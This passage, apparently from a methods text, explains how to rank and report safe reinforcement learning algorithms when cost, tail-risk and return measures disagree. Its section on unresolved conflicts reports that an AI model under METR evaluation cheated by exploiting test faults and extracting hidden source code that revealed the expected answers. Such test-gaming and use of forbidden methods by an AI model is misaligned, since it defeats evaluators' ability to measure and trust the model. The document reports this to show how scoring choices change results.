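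2. Of two agents that satisfy the constraint and trained for the same number of steps, one dominates the other if it is strictly better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure.

This rule is a *partial order*, meaning that it leaves some pairs of agents unranked. Two agents are unranked if both break the constraint, or if both satisfy it but one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate. Ray and colleagues present it as one of several possible rules and expect different situations to need different ones.

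With a budget of 25, the rule ranks A above B because B's final cost of 30 is over budget. A's peak of 60 doesn't affect the ranking. If the budget were 35, both would comply, and A would dominate because of its lower cost rate, unless B had the higher return.

The rule gives a less sensible answer for the five algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested on PointGoal1. Only CPO met the budget on average, so the rule ranks it above the other four and leaves those unranked against each other, even though CPO made little progress on the task and had the second-worst tail.

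To compare algorithms across tasks, Ray and colleagues average the violations, counting any cost within the budget as zero violation, so a very safe result on one task can't offset a violation on another. They accept an average violation within noise of zero, which leaves some room for judgement.

Other researchers turned the idea into a strict sequence of comparisons that usually produces a winner. Among the algorithms within the cost limit, Ji and colleagues mark the one with the highest reward as best. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also checks the limit first, then compares reward among the methods that meet it. *SafeDreamer* (2023) adds a third step: if agents have similar rewards, it prefers the one whose cost converges faster.

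Ranking algorithms by how fast their costs converge when their returns are "similar", and by return otherwise, can produce a circle. Suppose returns within 5 of each other count as similar, and algorithms X, Y and Z have returns of 100, 104 and 108. X's cost converges fastest and Z's slowest. Then X beats Y and Y beats Z on convergence, but Z beats X on return. Fixed bands of return, such as 100 to 104 and 105 to 109, would avoid the circle, but would put 104 and 105 in different bands.

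The choice of limit also matters. Tomilin and colleagues contrast driving, where unpredictable pedestrians can make perfect safety unattainable, with the control of nuclear reactors, which leaves no margin for error. When they retrained PPOLag with limits of 15 and 35, the stricter limit reduced reward far more than the looser one increased it.

### What counts as a win in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues summarise CRAX with two figures per algorithm, its number of wins and its safe share. There are 24 contests, one for each of the eight tasks at each of three difficulty levels. An algorithm wins a contest if it has the highest reward among the algorithms with a cost below 25. Its safe share is the percentage of tasks on which its cost was below 25.

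| Algorithm | Wins | Safe share |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, which ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% |

P3O ranks first by wins and PPOLag ranks first by safe share, but neither column shows how far an algorithm exceeded the limit. P3O's seven failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, and PPOLag's only failure had a cost of 25.3, while PPO's costs reached 1,245.

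Many of these algorithms steer their cost towards the limit of 25, so tiny differences in cost decide some wins. On the easiest navigation task, FOCOPS had the highest reward, but PPOLag won because FOCOPS had a cost of 25.1. With a limit of 27, the same results give P3O seven wins, FOCOPS six, CRPO five and PPOLag one.

Counting only first places also exaggerates P3O's lead over PPOLag. When the two are compared directly, first on whether they meet the limit and then on reward, P3O is better in 14 contests and PPOLag in nine, and both miss the limit in the remaining one. At the lowest difficulty, PPOLag leads five to two.

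Some wins mean very little. PPO, which ignores cost, won on the easiest version of the low-ceiling task and the middle version of the hazard-stepping task. Its costs there were 20.2 and 21.8, both within the budget, so these wins don't show that it can respect a constraint. P3O won the hardest six-legged walking task with a reward of 0.1, because no algorithm within budget earned more. PPO earned 15.6 there, but at a cost of 135.9. Requiring a minimum reward would have left this task without a winner.

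A team training on real equipment should hesitate to choose P3O for its eight wins, because P3O violated the constraint most during training on nearly every task where violations occurred.

### Dominance

Hou and colleagues compared their own algorithm, BCPPO, with six others on five tasks, which makes 30 pairs. They used dominance alone, without first checking a cost limit. Their two measures were average return and the average cost per step in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. BCPPO dominated in 13 pairs and was never dominated. In the other 17, one algorithm had the better return and the other had the lower cost in the worst episodes.

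If two algorithms were equally good and the errors in the two measures were independent, each would dominate the other a quarter of the time, so thirty such pairs would give BCPPO 7.5 wins and 7.5 defeats on average. Its 13 wins and no defeats look better than luck, but all six comparisons on a task use the same five BCPPO runs, so one lucky set of runs could produce several wins at once. Hou and colleagues found only three pairs in which the 95 per cent intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures, and they did not correct those intervals for multiple comparisons.

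Dominance does not account for the size of a difference. On the Hopper task, BCPPO had a return of 773 and a tail cost of 0.013, while CPO had a return of 2,341 and a tail cost of 0.015. Few users would give up two thirds of the return for such a small gain in safety, yet dominance leaves the pair unranked. An idle policy can also remain undominated. On Goal1, WCSAC had a return of about zero, but no other algorithm dominated it because it had the lowest tail cost of the seven.

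Each added measure makes it less likely that one algorithm dominates another, so a researcher who ranks only by dominance will leave more pairs unranked. For two equally good algorithms and $m$ independent measures, the chance that one beats the other on every measure is $1/2^{m-1}$, which is 50 per cent with two measures and 6 per cent with five.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum turns several measures into one score. If final cost has weight $w$ and peak cost has weight $1-w$, the scores from the invented example are

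$$S_A=20w+60(1-w)=60-40w,\qquad S_B=30w+30(1-w)=30.$$

The lower score wins, so A wins if $w$ is above 0.75 and B wins if it is below. This means A is the right choice if one unit of final cost matters more than three times as much as one unit of peak cost.

The weight is meaningful only relative to the units of the measures. Researchers often rescale each measure so that the best algorithm scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A then scores $1-w$ and B scores $w$, which moves the turning point to 0.5. With a weight of 0.6 on final cost, rescaling changes the winner from B to A.

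A weighted sum can also exclude a reasonable compromise. Suppose algorithm C has a final cost of 26 and a peak of 50, so neither A nor B dominates it. Its score is $50-24w$, which beats A only when $w$ is below 0.625 and B only when $w$ is above 0.83, so no weight ranks C first. But a user who requires a final cost of at most 27 and a peak of at most 55 can accept only C.

Ray and colleagues object to building a fixed trade-off between reward and safety into an agent's objective, because a designer who adds a penalty for danger to the reward can't tell beforehand what size of penalty will produce the required level of safety. The objection is weaker for comparisons of finished algorithms, because the size of the penalty no longer affects what the agent learns and anyone can recalculate the scores with a different penalty.

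### Lower confidence bounds

A *lower confidence bound* is a weighted sum of average performance and spread. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, recommend it for comparing policies whose return varies between episodes:

$$\mathrm{LCB}=P-\alpha\sigma,$$

where $P$ is the mean return, $\sigma$ a measure of spread and $\alpha$ a number that the user chooses. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the tail share in CVaR.) With $\alpha=0$ the score is the ordinary mean.

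They measured spread by the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the returns from their median. They trained each algorithm ten times and ran every policy for 256 episodes. On Ant, a four-legged robot, with randomly varied starting states, SAC had a mean return of 7,269, and R-ES, an evolutionary method that also optimises for consistency, had 5,156. With $\alpha$ at 2,000, the order reversed, to 3,646 for SAC and 4,865 for R-ES.

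R-ES overtakes SAC only when $\alpha$ exceeds roughly 1,300. The spread was 1.70 for SAC and 0.11 for R-ES, so a user would have to value a one-point reduction in spread as highly as 1,300 points of return to prefer R-ES. With random disturbances to the robot's actions, SAC's spread rose to 119 while R-ES's was 0.55, and R-ES wins once $\alpha$ exceeds about 17. A value of $\alpha$ that suits one setting can therefore be absurd in another, and Flageat and colleagues suggest scaling return and spread to the same range to make $\alpha$ easier to interpret.

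For safety, the median absolute deviation has a worse defect, which appears in their own motivating example. A robot cooks a superb breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs the other 15 per cent. If all the superb breakfasts are equally good, more than half of the outcomes equal the median, so the median absolute deviation is zero and no choice of $\alpha$ penalises the burnt eggs.

The same thing happens to A's final policy, which has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in 10. Because lower cost is safer, we add the spread to the mean. A scores 20 and B scores 30 for any $\alpha$, because both have a median absolute deviation of zero. With the standard deviation, which is 60 for A and 0 for B, B ranks as safer when $\alpha$ exceeds one sixth. Flageat and colleagues also report results with the standard deviation, and a user who worries about rare harm should prefer it or use CVaR.

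They see an advantage in letting the user choose $\alpha$ after the runs, when all the statistics are available. But someone who has seen the results can pick the value that makes their preferred algorithm win. In a comparison meant to persuade others, researchers should fix $\alpha$ before the runs.

### Average ranks

Ranking the algorithms on each measure and averaging the ranks avoids the problem of units, but adding a third algorithm can reverse the order of the first two. The table uses five measures from the first section and adds algorithm D, whose costs are 50, 40, 40, 40 and 40.

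| Measure over training | A | B | D | Ranks of A and B alone | Ranks of A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 20 | 30 | 40 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Average cost | 28 | 30 | 42 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Evaluations over budget | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Peak cost | 60 | 30 | 50 | 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Standard deviation | 16 | 0 | 4 | 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Average rank | | | | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.8, 1.7, 2.5 |

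Adding D to the comparison moves B ahead of A, even though neither has changed. Nobody would choose D, because B dominates it. D affects the order of A and B only because it falls between them on peak cost and standard deviation, which pushes A from second to third on both.

Averaging ranks also counts the same advantage more than once when measures overlap. Final cost, average cost and evaluations over budget all favor A because its cost is low after the first evaluation. Keeping only final cost from these three would put B ahead, even without D.

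In *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) combined ranks on five measures to compare eight algorithms that set lockdowns and vaccination drives in a simulated community of 1,000 people. The measures were mean reward, median reward, the share of test runs that ended in the best state, and two measures of how many of the possible situations and actions each algorithm tried during training.

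When good masks were plentiful, TD3 ranked first because it had explored more. But NR_BN_TD3, a variant trained with uncertainty about both states and actions, had a higher mean reward (2.940 against 2.853) and a higher median reward, and it reached a best ending in 100 per cent of test runs, against 35 per cent for TD3. Exploration can help an algorithm learn, but it doesn't benefit people living under the finished policy, so a health authority would have good reason to prefer NR_BN_TD3.

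The algorithm NR_DDPG ranked seventh of eight in one scenario but first in the other, where good masks were scarce. Its published rank total there is 5, which would require first place on all five measures, but another algorithm had a higher mean reward and a larger share of best endings. Gaur and colleagues must have left out a measure or calculated the total differently from how they described it.

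### A single score or a partial order

The error in that total was found because a single score can be audited. Anyone with the measures and the formula can recalculate it, change a weight and see whether the winner changes. A score also forces a decision, which is useful to a team that has to deploy something. If the team refuses to rank the candidates, it may choose by habit or price instead.

However, a single score can hide a value judgement. Few readers would guess that weighting the ranks on five measures equally gave exploration two-fifths of the total weight. A partial order needs no weights, and it shows directly that some choices depend on what the user cares about.

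But a partial order still involves a hidden choice, because somebody selects the measures, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If a researcher reports only final cost, average cost and evaluations over budget, A dominates B. If the researcher adds peak cost, A and B are unranked.

Benchmark designers usually don't know whether their readers will train in simulators or on the street. If neither algorithm dominates, they should leave the pair unranked and state when each is better, such as when the weight on final cost is above or below 0.75. Readers can then choose between the algorithms using their own weights.

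Before the experiment, a team with a particular use in mind can name one primary measure, set limits on the others and require a minimum return. If two candidates meet every limit and differ on the primary measure by less than the noise, the team can choose between them on price or speed. If none meets the limits, a ranking may still help researchers improve the algorithms, but it gives the team no reason to deploy the highest-ranked one.

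## Reporting results on which the measures disagree

A team has to show readers that it chose its primary measure before seeing the results. When final cost and peak cost rank two algorithms differently, the team can present either ranking as the main finding, and both versions will read equally well. A dated plan removes most of the doubt about when the team chose its measure, and complete results let readers with other priorities reach their own conclusions.

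### Before the runs

A plan for comparing two algorithms fits on one page. The entries here are invented.

| Item | Example entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Primary measure | CVaR of the final policy, computed for each run and then averaged | Picking whichever measure favours the new algorithm |
| Tail share | 0.1 | Moving the share until the order changes |
| Secondary measures | Mean cost, peak cost, accumulated violation, return | Leaving out the unfavourable ones |
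| Checkpoint rule | Last checkpoint, after 10 million steps | Stopping at a lucky moment or switching to the best checkpoint |
| Evaluation frequency | 20 evaluations of 100 episodes | Changing the peak by looking more or less often |
| Runs | 10 per algorithm | Adding runs until a difference is significant |
| Exclusions | Hardware failures only | Dropping an unsafe run as an outlier |

The plan should state the number of runs, because repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. A researcher who tests after five runs, and again after ten if the first test finds no significant difference, has roughly an 8 per cent chance of a false positive instead of 5 per cent.

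In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues decided in advance which settings to test, which combinations to allow and how to define the flip rate. They saved these rules as a commit, a dated entry in a project's version history. They also list the choices they made after seeing the results: which pairs of models to highlight, two illustrative pass marks, and a smaller set of settings for a robustness check. A commit's date usually comes from the author's own computer, so a copy deposited with a third party is better evidence of when the rules were set.

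Researchers can have good reasons to change their plans. Li and colleagues report that they replaced one of their three models because access restrictions would have made the work hard to reproduce, and that they reran everything after an audit found eight faults in their code. The audit deserves more scrutiny than the replacement, because researchers tend to look harder for faults when a result disappoints them.

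The plan should also fix the size of each evaluation. Verma trained a search agent, a language model that looks up information to answer questions, and at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 55.6 per cent when Verma later used 500 questions. Verma now requires 500 questions for choosing a checkpoint, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, and considers that enough to detect a 5-point difference. But that margin applies to a single score. The margin for the difference between two checkpoints is about 6.2 points if they answer separate sets of 500 questions, and usually smaller if they answer the same set.

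### The cost of choosing afterwards

Suppose two algorithms are equally safe, and a researcher compares them on five independent measures. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing that the new algorithm is safer. The chance that at least one test does so is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23.$$

If a researcher reports only the measure that gave the desired result, readers will assume a 5 per cent false-positive rate when the real rate is 23 per cent.

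Safety measures usually overlap, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm in favour of the new algorithm. If each pair of the five test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, that chance would be about 17 per cent. Two-sided tests also lower it, because half of the false alarms then favour the old algorithm. With two-sided tests and independent measures, it would be 12 per cent. Other choices raise it, since five measures with two checkpoint rules make ten possible results.

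This can happen without dishonesty, since a researcher who sees that the new algorithm has a low peak cost may sincerely come to believe that peaks matter most. Readers should be suspicious when a paper changes its headline measure from task to task, reports a headline measure that its description of the method doesn't mention, or uses an unusual tail share without giving a reason.

### After the runs

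The results should include every measure in the plan for every algorithm, including ties and defeats. For each comparison that matters, readers need an interval for the difference, because separate intervals for the two algorithms can mislead. Suppose two algorithms have mean costs of 20 and 30, each with a standard error of 3. Their 95 per cent intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is about 2 to 18, which excludes zero.

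With ten runs or fewer, a plot can show each run as a dot. Readers can then see whether an average of 40 comes from ten similar policies or from nine safe policies and one very unsafe policy. If two measures rank a pair of algorithms differently, the researcher should call the reversal established only if both differences pass the test described earlier, and otherwise call it unresolved.

The raw costs should go online, labelled by episode, checkpoint and run. Two algorithms with ten runs, 20 checkpoints and 100 episodes each produce 40,000 numbers, which fit in a small file. Anyone can then calculate CVaR at another tail share, pool the episodes instead of averaging the runs, or apply a different budget, none of which is possible from published averages. The costs of the training episodes should be included too.

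Researchers should also report work they did not finish. Tetteh and Fleming kept 38 training runs from their attempts to control the tail on navigation tasks, 29 of them on PointGoal1. Their main plot for PointGoal1 shows only 17 policies, and they explain that the others lack the standard set of test episodes. They also print training curves for all 38 runs, so readers can check whether the missing ones looked any better. Verma started removing parts of a reward function one at a time to see which mattered. One of these experiments ran out of memory, one was paused early and a third had not begun. Verma lists all three and draws a tentative conclusion only from the one that ran out of memory.

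The amount of tuning matters for the same reason. After searching through roughly 600 configurations, Tarasov and Katzschmann fixed the design and tried 16 combinations of the two remaining settings for the main comparisons. Readers who know this number can allow for the effect of choosing the best combination. If all 16 were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 1.8 standard errors too high on average. On OGBench, their main benchmark, they chose the combination using one task in each environment and reused it on that environment's other tasks, where this bias should be smaller.

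### Claims that go beyond the results

**Bold type.** Most readers take a bold number to be the best one, but authors use bold in different ways. Tetteh and Fleming put a CVaR in bold if every run was within budget. Hou and colleagues use bold for algorithms that no other algorithm dominates on average return and CVaR, a rule that five of the seven algorithms on the Hopper task satisfy. Both groups explain their rule. Bold can mislead when an author uses it for the lowest cost without checking the noise, because 17.6 then looks like a win over 19.9 even if ten more runs could reverse the order. If no difference is established, the column should have no bold type.

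Calling two algorithms comparable requires more evidence than a non-significant difference. Suppose two algorithms have mean costs of 20 and 30 over three runs each, with a standard deviation of 12 between runs. The difference is not significant (p = 0.37), but its 95 per cent interval extends from −17 to 37, so the second algorithm could easily be much less safe. To show that the two are comparable, a researcher has to name a margin in advance, such as 5 units, and find that the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lies within it. Even if the algorithms were equal, the researcher would need about 99 runs of each for an 80 per cent chance of showing that they are comparable.

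Claims about return can be vague in the same way. Tetteh and Fleming write that Lagrangian methods trained with a lower budget became tail-safe on locomotion tasks "without collapsing return", but they don't specify how much return a method may lose. On HalfCheetah, the tail-safe SAC-Lagrangian policy had a return of 1,693, about half of the 3,255 that SAC-Lagrangian averaged with the ordinary budget. Readers have both numbers and can judge whether that is a collapse.

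A paper could truthfully call algorithm B's training "exceptionally stable" even though B was over budget at every evaluation in the first section's example. A reader who sees a claim about stability should check the cost in the same row of the table.

A paper that reports a composite score should also give its formula, its weights and the separate measures that go into it. Readers can then remove one measure at a time and see whether a different algorithm ranks first. If one does, the result depends on the weights, and the paper should justify them.

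Hou and colleagues report their results selectively in the abstract of *BCPPO*. They write that no competitor had both a higher return and a lower CVaR than their algorithm on any task. This is true, but by their published averages, 17 of the 35 combinations of algorithm and task are undominated in this sense, although only BCPPO is undominated on all five tasks. They also write that BCPPO did at least as well as every competitor on both measures on Push1, but they wait until the body of the paper to add that the intervals support this for two of the six competitors. They are otherwise careful in the body, where they explicitly reject any claim of highest return, lowest CVaR or general superiority.

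Verma titles one chapter "A 4B Agent That Beats Its Weight, Honestly". The agent, which has 4 billion parameters, beat a published agent with 3 billion on two of six benchmarks, but its average score was lower, at 28.2 per cent against 33.9. Verma reports both averages and explains the losses in the chapter, but someone who reads only the table of contents will think the 4B agent did better overall.

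### A model report on PointGoal1

Suppose a writer has named mean cost as the primary measure and has to summarise the PointGoal1 comparison from the published averages. The overclaiming versions below are invented, and Tetteh and Fleming make none of these claims. For CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, the overclaiming table might be:

| Algorithm | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | **19** | 2.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | **25.7** |

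A better layout gives each measure a row:

| Measure | CPO (3 runs) | TRPO-Lagrangian (3 runs) | Difference | 95% interval | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost (primary) | 19 | 47 | −28 | not published | not published |
| CVaR at 0.1, averaged over runs | 139 | 110 | +29 | not published | not published |
| Return | 2.9 | 25.7 | −22.8 | not published | not published |

The new table identifies the primary measure, so readers know which row determines the ranking. It includes CVaR because the algorithms' order reverses on that measure, and it gives the number of runs because three is very few. It no longer uses bold type, because averages alone don't show which differences exceed the noise.

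The empty columns stay in the table to show what is missing. If the CVaRs varied between runs as much as they typically did on the other navigation tasks, the interval for the difference of 29 would be about −132 to 190, which would be too wide to conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian has the safer tail.

The text needs the same treatment. The first three rows are the result section, and the last is a sentence for the abstract.

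| Overclaiming version | Model version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| CPO is the safest algorithm on PointGoal1, with 60 per cent less cost than its nearest rival. | On mean cost, the primary measure, CPO averaged 19 and the other four algorithms 47 to 55, with three or four runs each and no published spread. | Readers can't tell which measure "safest" refers to, and a percentage without the number of runs sounds more certain than it is. |
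| It is the only algorithm that satisfies the safety constraint. | CPO's average was the only one within the budget of 25, but its return was 2.9, against 10.2 to 25.7 for the others. | An average of 19 doesn't prove that every run met the budget, and the low return suggests that CPO incurred little cost because it did little. |
| Its tail risk is comparable to that of the other methods. | On CVaR at 0.1, CPO ranked fourth of five, all five exceeded the budget at least fourfold, and none of the changes in order is established. | "Comparable" needs a margin and an interval, and the reader should learn that every tail was far over budget. |
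| CPO sets a new standard for safe navigation, cutting cost by 60 per cent. | On PointGoal1, only CPO had an average cost within budget, but it made little progress on the task, and all five algorithms exceeded the budget in their worst episodes. | Many readers see only the abstract, so it has to include the results that count against CPO. |

The model versions are longer, but not by much, and they still say which algorithm did best on the primary measure.

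### Conflicts that stay unresolved

Some disagreements remain after all the checks, and two recent examples show how to report them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator scores these attempts.

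| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR says which rule is its standard one, so readers can see that it did not pick the rule to suit this model. But using a standard rule doesn't make an estimate reliable, and METR also says that none of the three figures is a robust measurement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours, for example, covers only the uncertainty that remains if cheating counts as failure, and the other two estimates lie outside it.

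METR still concludes that the model is not far ahead of others, but bases this on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed no conclusions, though OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

Verma had two evaluations of the same search agent, both with 500 questions per dataset. The average score was 30.8 per cent in one and about 23.1 per cent in the other. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 7.7-point gap. Each average covers several datasets, and even with only 500 questions in total, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors. Something in the procedure must have differed. The possible causes Verma lists include the question files, the instructions for the search tool, the software that reads the answers and the saved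 checkpoint.

Verma leaves both figures in the book and uses neither as the headline result. Averaging them would have given 27 per cent, which neither evaluation produced. This version of the agent ranked above its predecessors in both evaluations, so Verma keeps that conclusion but doesn't settle on a score. Re-running the evaluation while changing one possible cause at a time would probably show why the figures differ.

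### Reporting checklists

Chan and colleagues recommend computing all their reliability measures and stating everything that can affect them: window sizes, filter settings, evaluation frequency, length of training, episodes per evaluation, environment settings and random seeds. These must be the same for every algorithm compared. They advise looking at each task separately as well as at the average.

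More recently, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) recommends, among other things, stating the length of the experiment and why it suits the research question, tuning algorithms on one set of tasks and comparing them on another, and analysing tasks individually. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals and full distributions of returns. The choice of tasks alone can change a ranking. When Castro compared the algorithms DQN and Rainbow on Atari games, with five runs per game, their order depended on which games were in the average.

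Castro also found that two popular software libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others continue it. A similar default in a safety benchmark would change episode cost by changing how long episodes last.

For language models, Li and colleagues propose the GRID card, a form that records the test settings next to the score. To show why it is needed, they ran one model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages score different things under the same benchmark name, so a report has to state the package and version. Li and colleagues admit that somebody could still game the card by choosing favourable settings and disclosing them accurately.

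These checklists make results easier to reproduce, but none of them requires researchers to name one deciding measure before the runs. It is also unclear how often papers follow them. Castro says separate sets of tasks for tuning and comparison have become less common, but gives no count.

### Do more measures make selection easier?

A reader given six measures may remember only the one that supports what they already believed, and an author with six measures has more chances to find a favourable one. Reporting a single measure would avoid both problems, but if that measure is final cost, readers won't learn about the harm during training.

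Naming one primary measure and reporting the rest as secondary answers most of this objection. The main conclusion then depends on a single test with the stated error rate. The secondary results are descriptive, and if one is surprising, its measure can become the primary one in the next experiment. Authors who also want to make firm claims about secondary measures should correct for the number of tests.

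A dated plan doesn't stop authors from naming a measure on which they expect their own algorithm to win. The designer of an algorithm that limits CVaR will naturally choose CVaR, and the plan will make that choice look neutral. Authors can also learn the likely winner from pilot runs before they write the plan, so the plan should list those runs. Independent benchmark designers have less reason to favour one method, but they may choose a measure that suits few of their readers.

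Choosing a primary measure in advance also leaves open what to do when a secondary measure reveals something alarming. If a new algorithm wins on mean cost but one run in ten produces a dangerous policy, few people would deploy it just because the plan made mean cost the primary measure. Limits on the secondary measures, set in advance, cover the dangers the researchers anticipated. For other dangers, they have to depart from the plan and explain why.

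### A checklist for reviewers

1. Did the authors name the primary measure before the runs, and is there dated evidence?
2. Do the checkpoint rule, tail share, evaluation frequency and number of runs match the plan, with reasons for any change?
3. Does every planned measure appear for every algorithm, together with return?
4. Are there intervals for the differences and results for individual runs?
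5. Is each claimed reversal established on both measures?
6. Do bold numbers mark differences larger than the noise?
7. Does each claim that two algorithms are "comparable" come with a margin?
8. Can you recalculate any composite score and change its weights?
9. Does the abstract mention the most important unfavourable result?
10. Can you download the costs for each episode, checkpoint and run?
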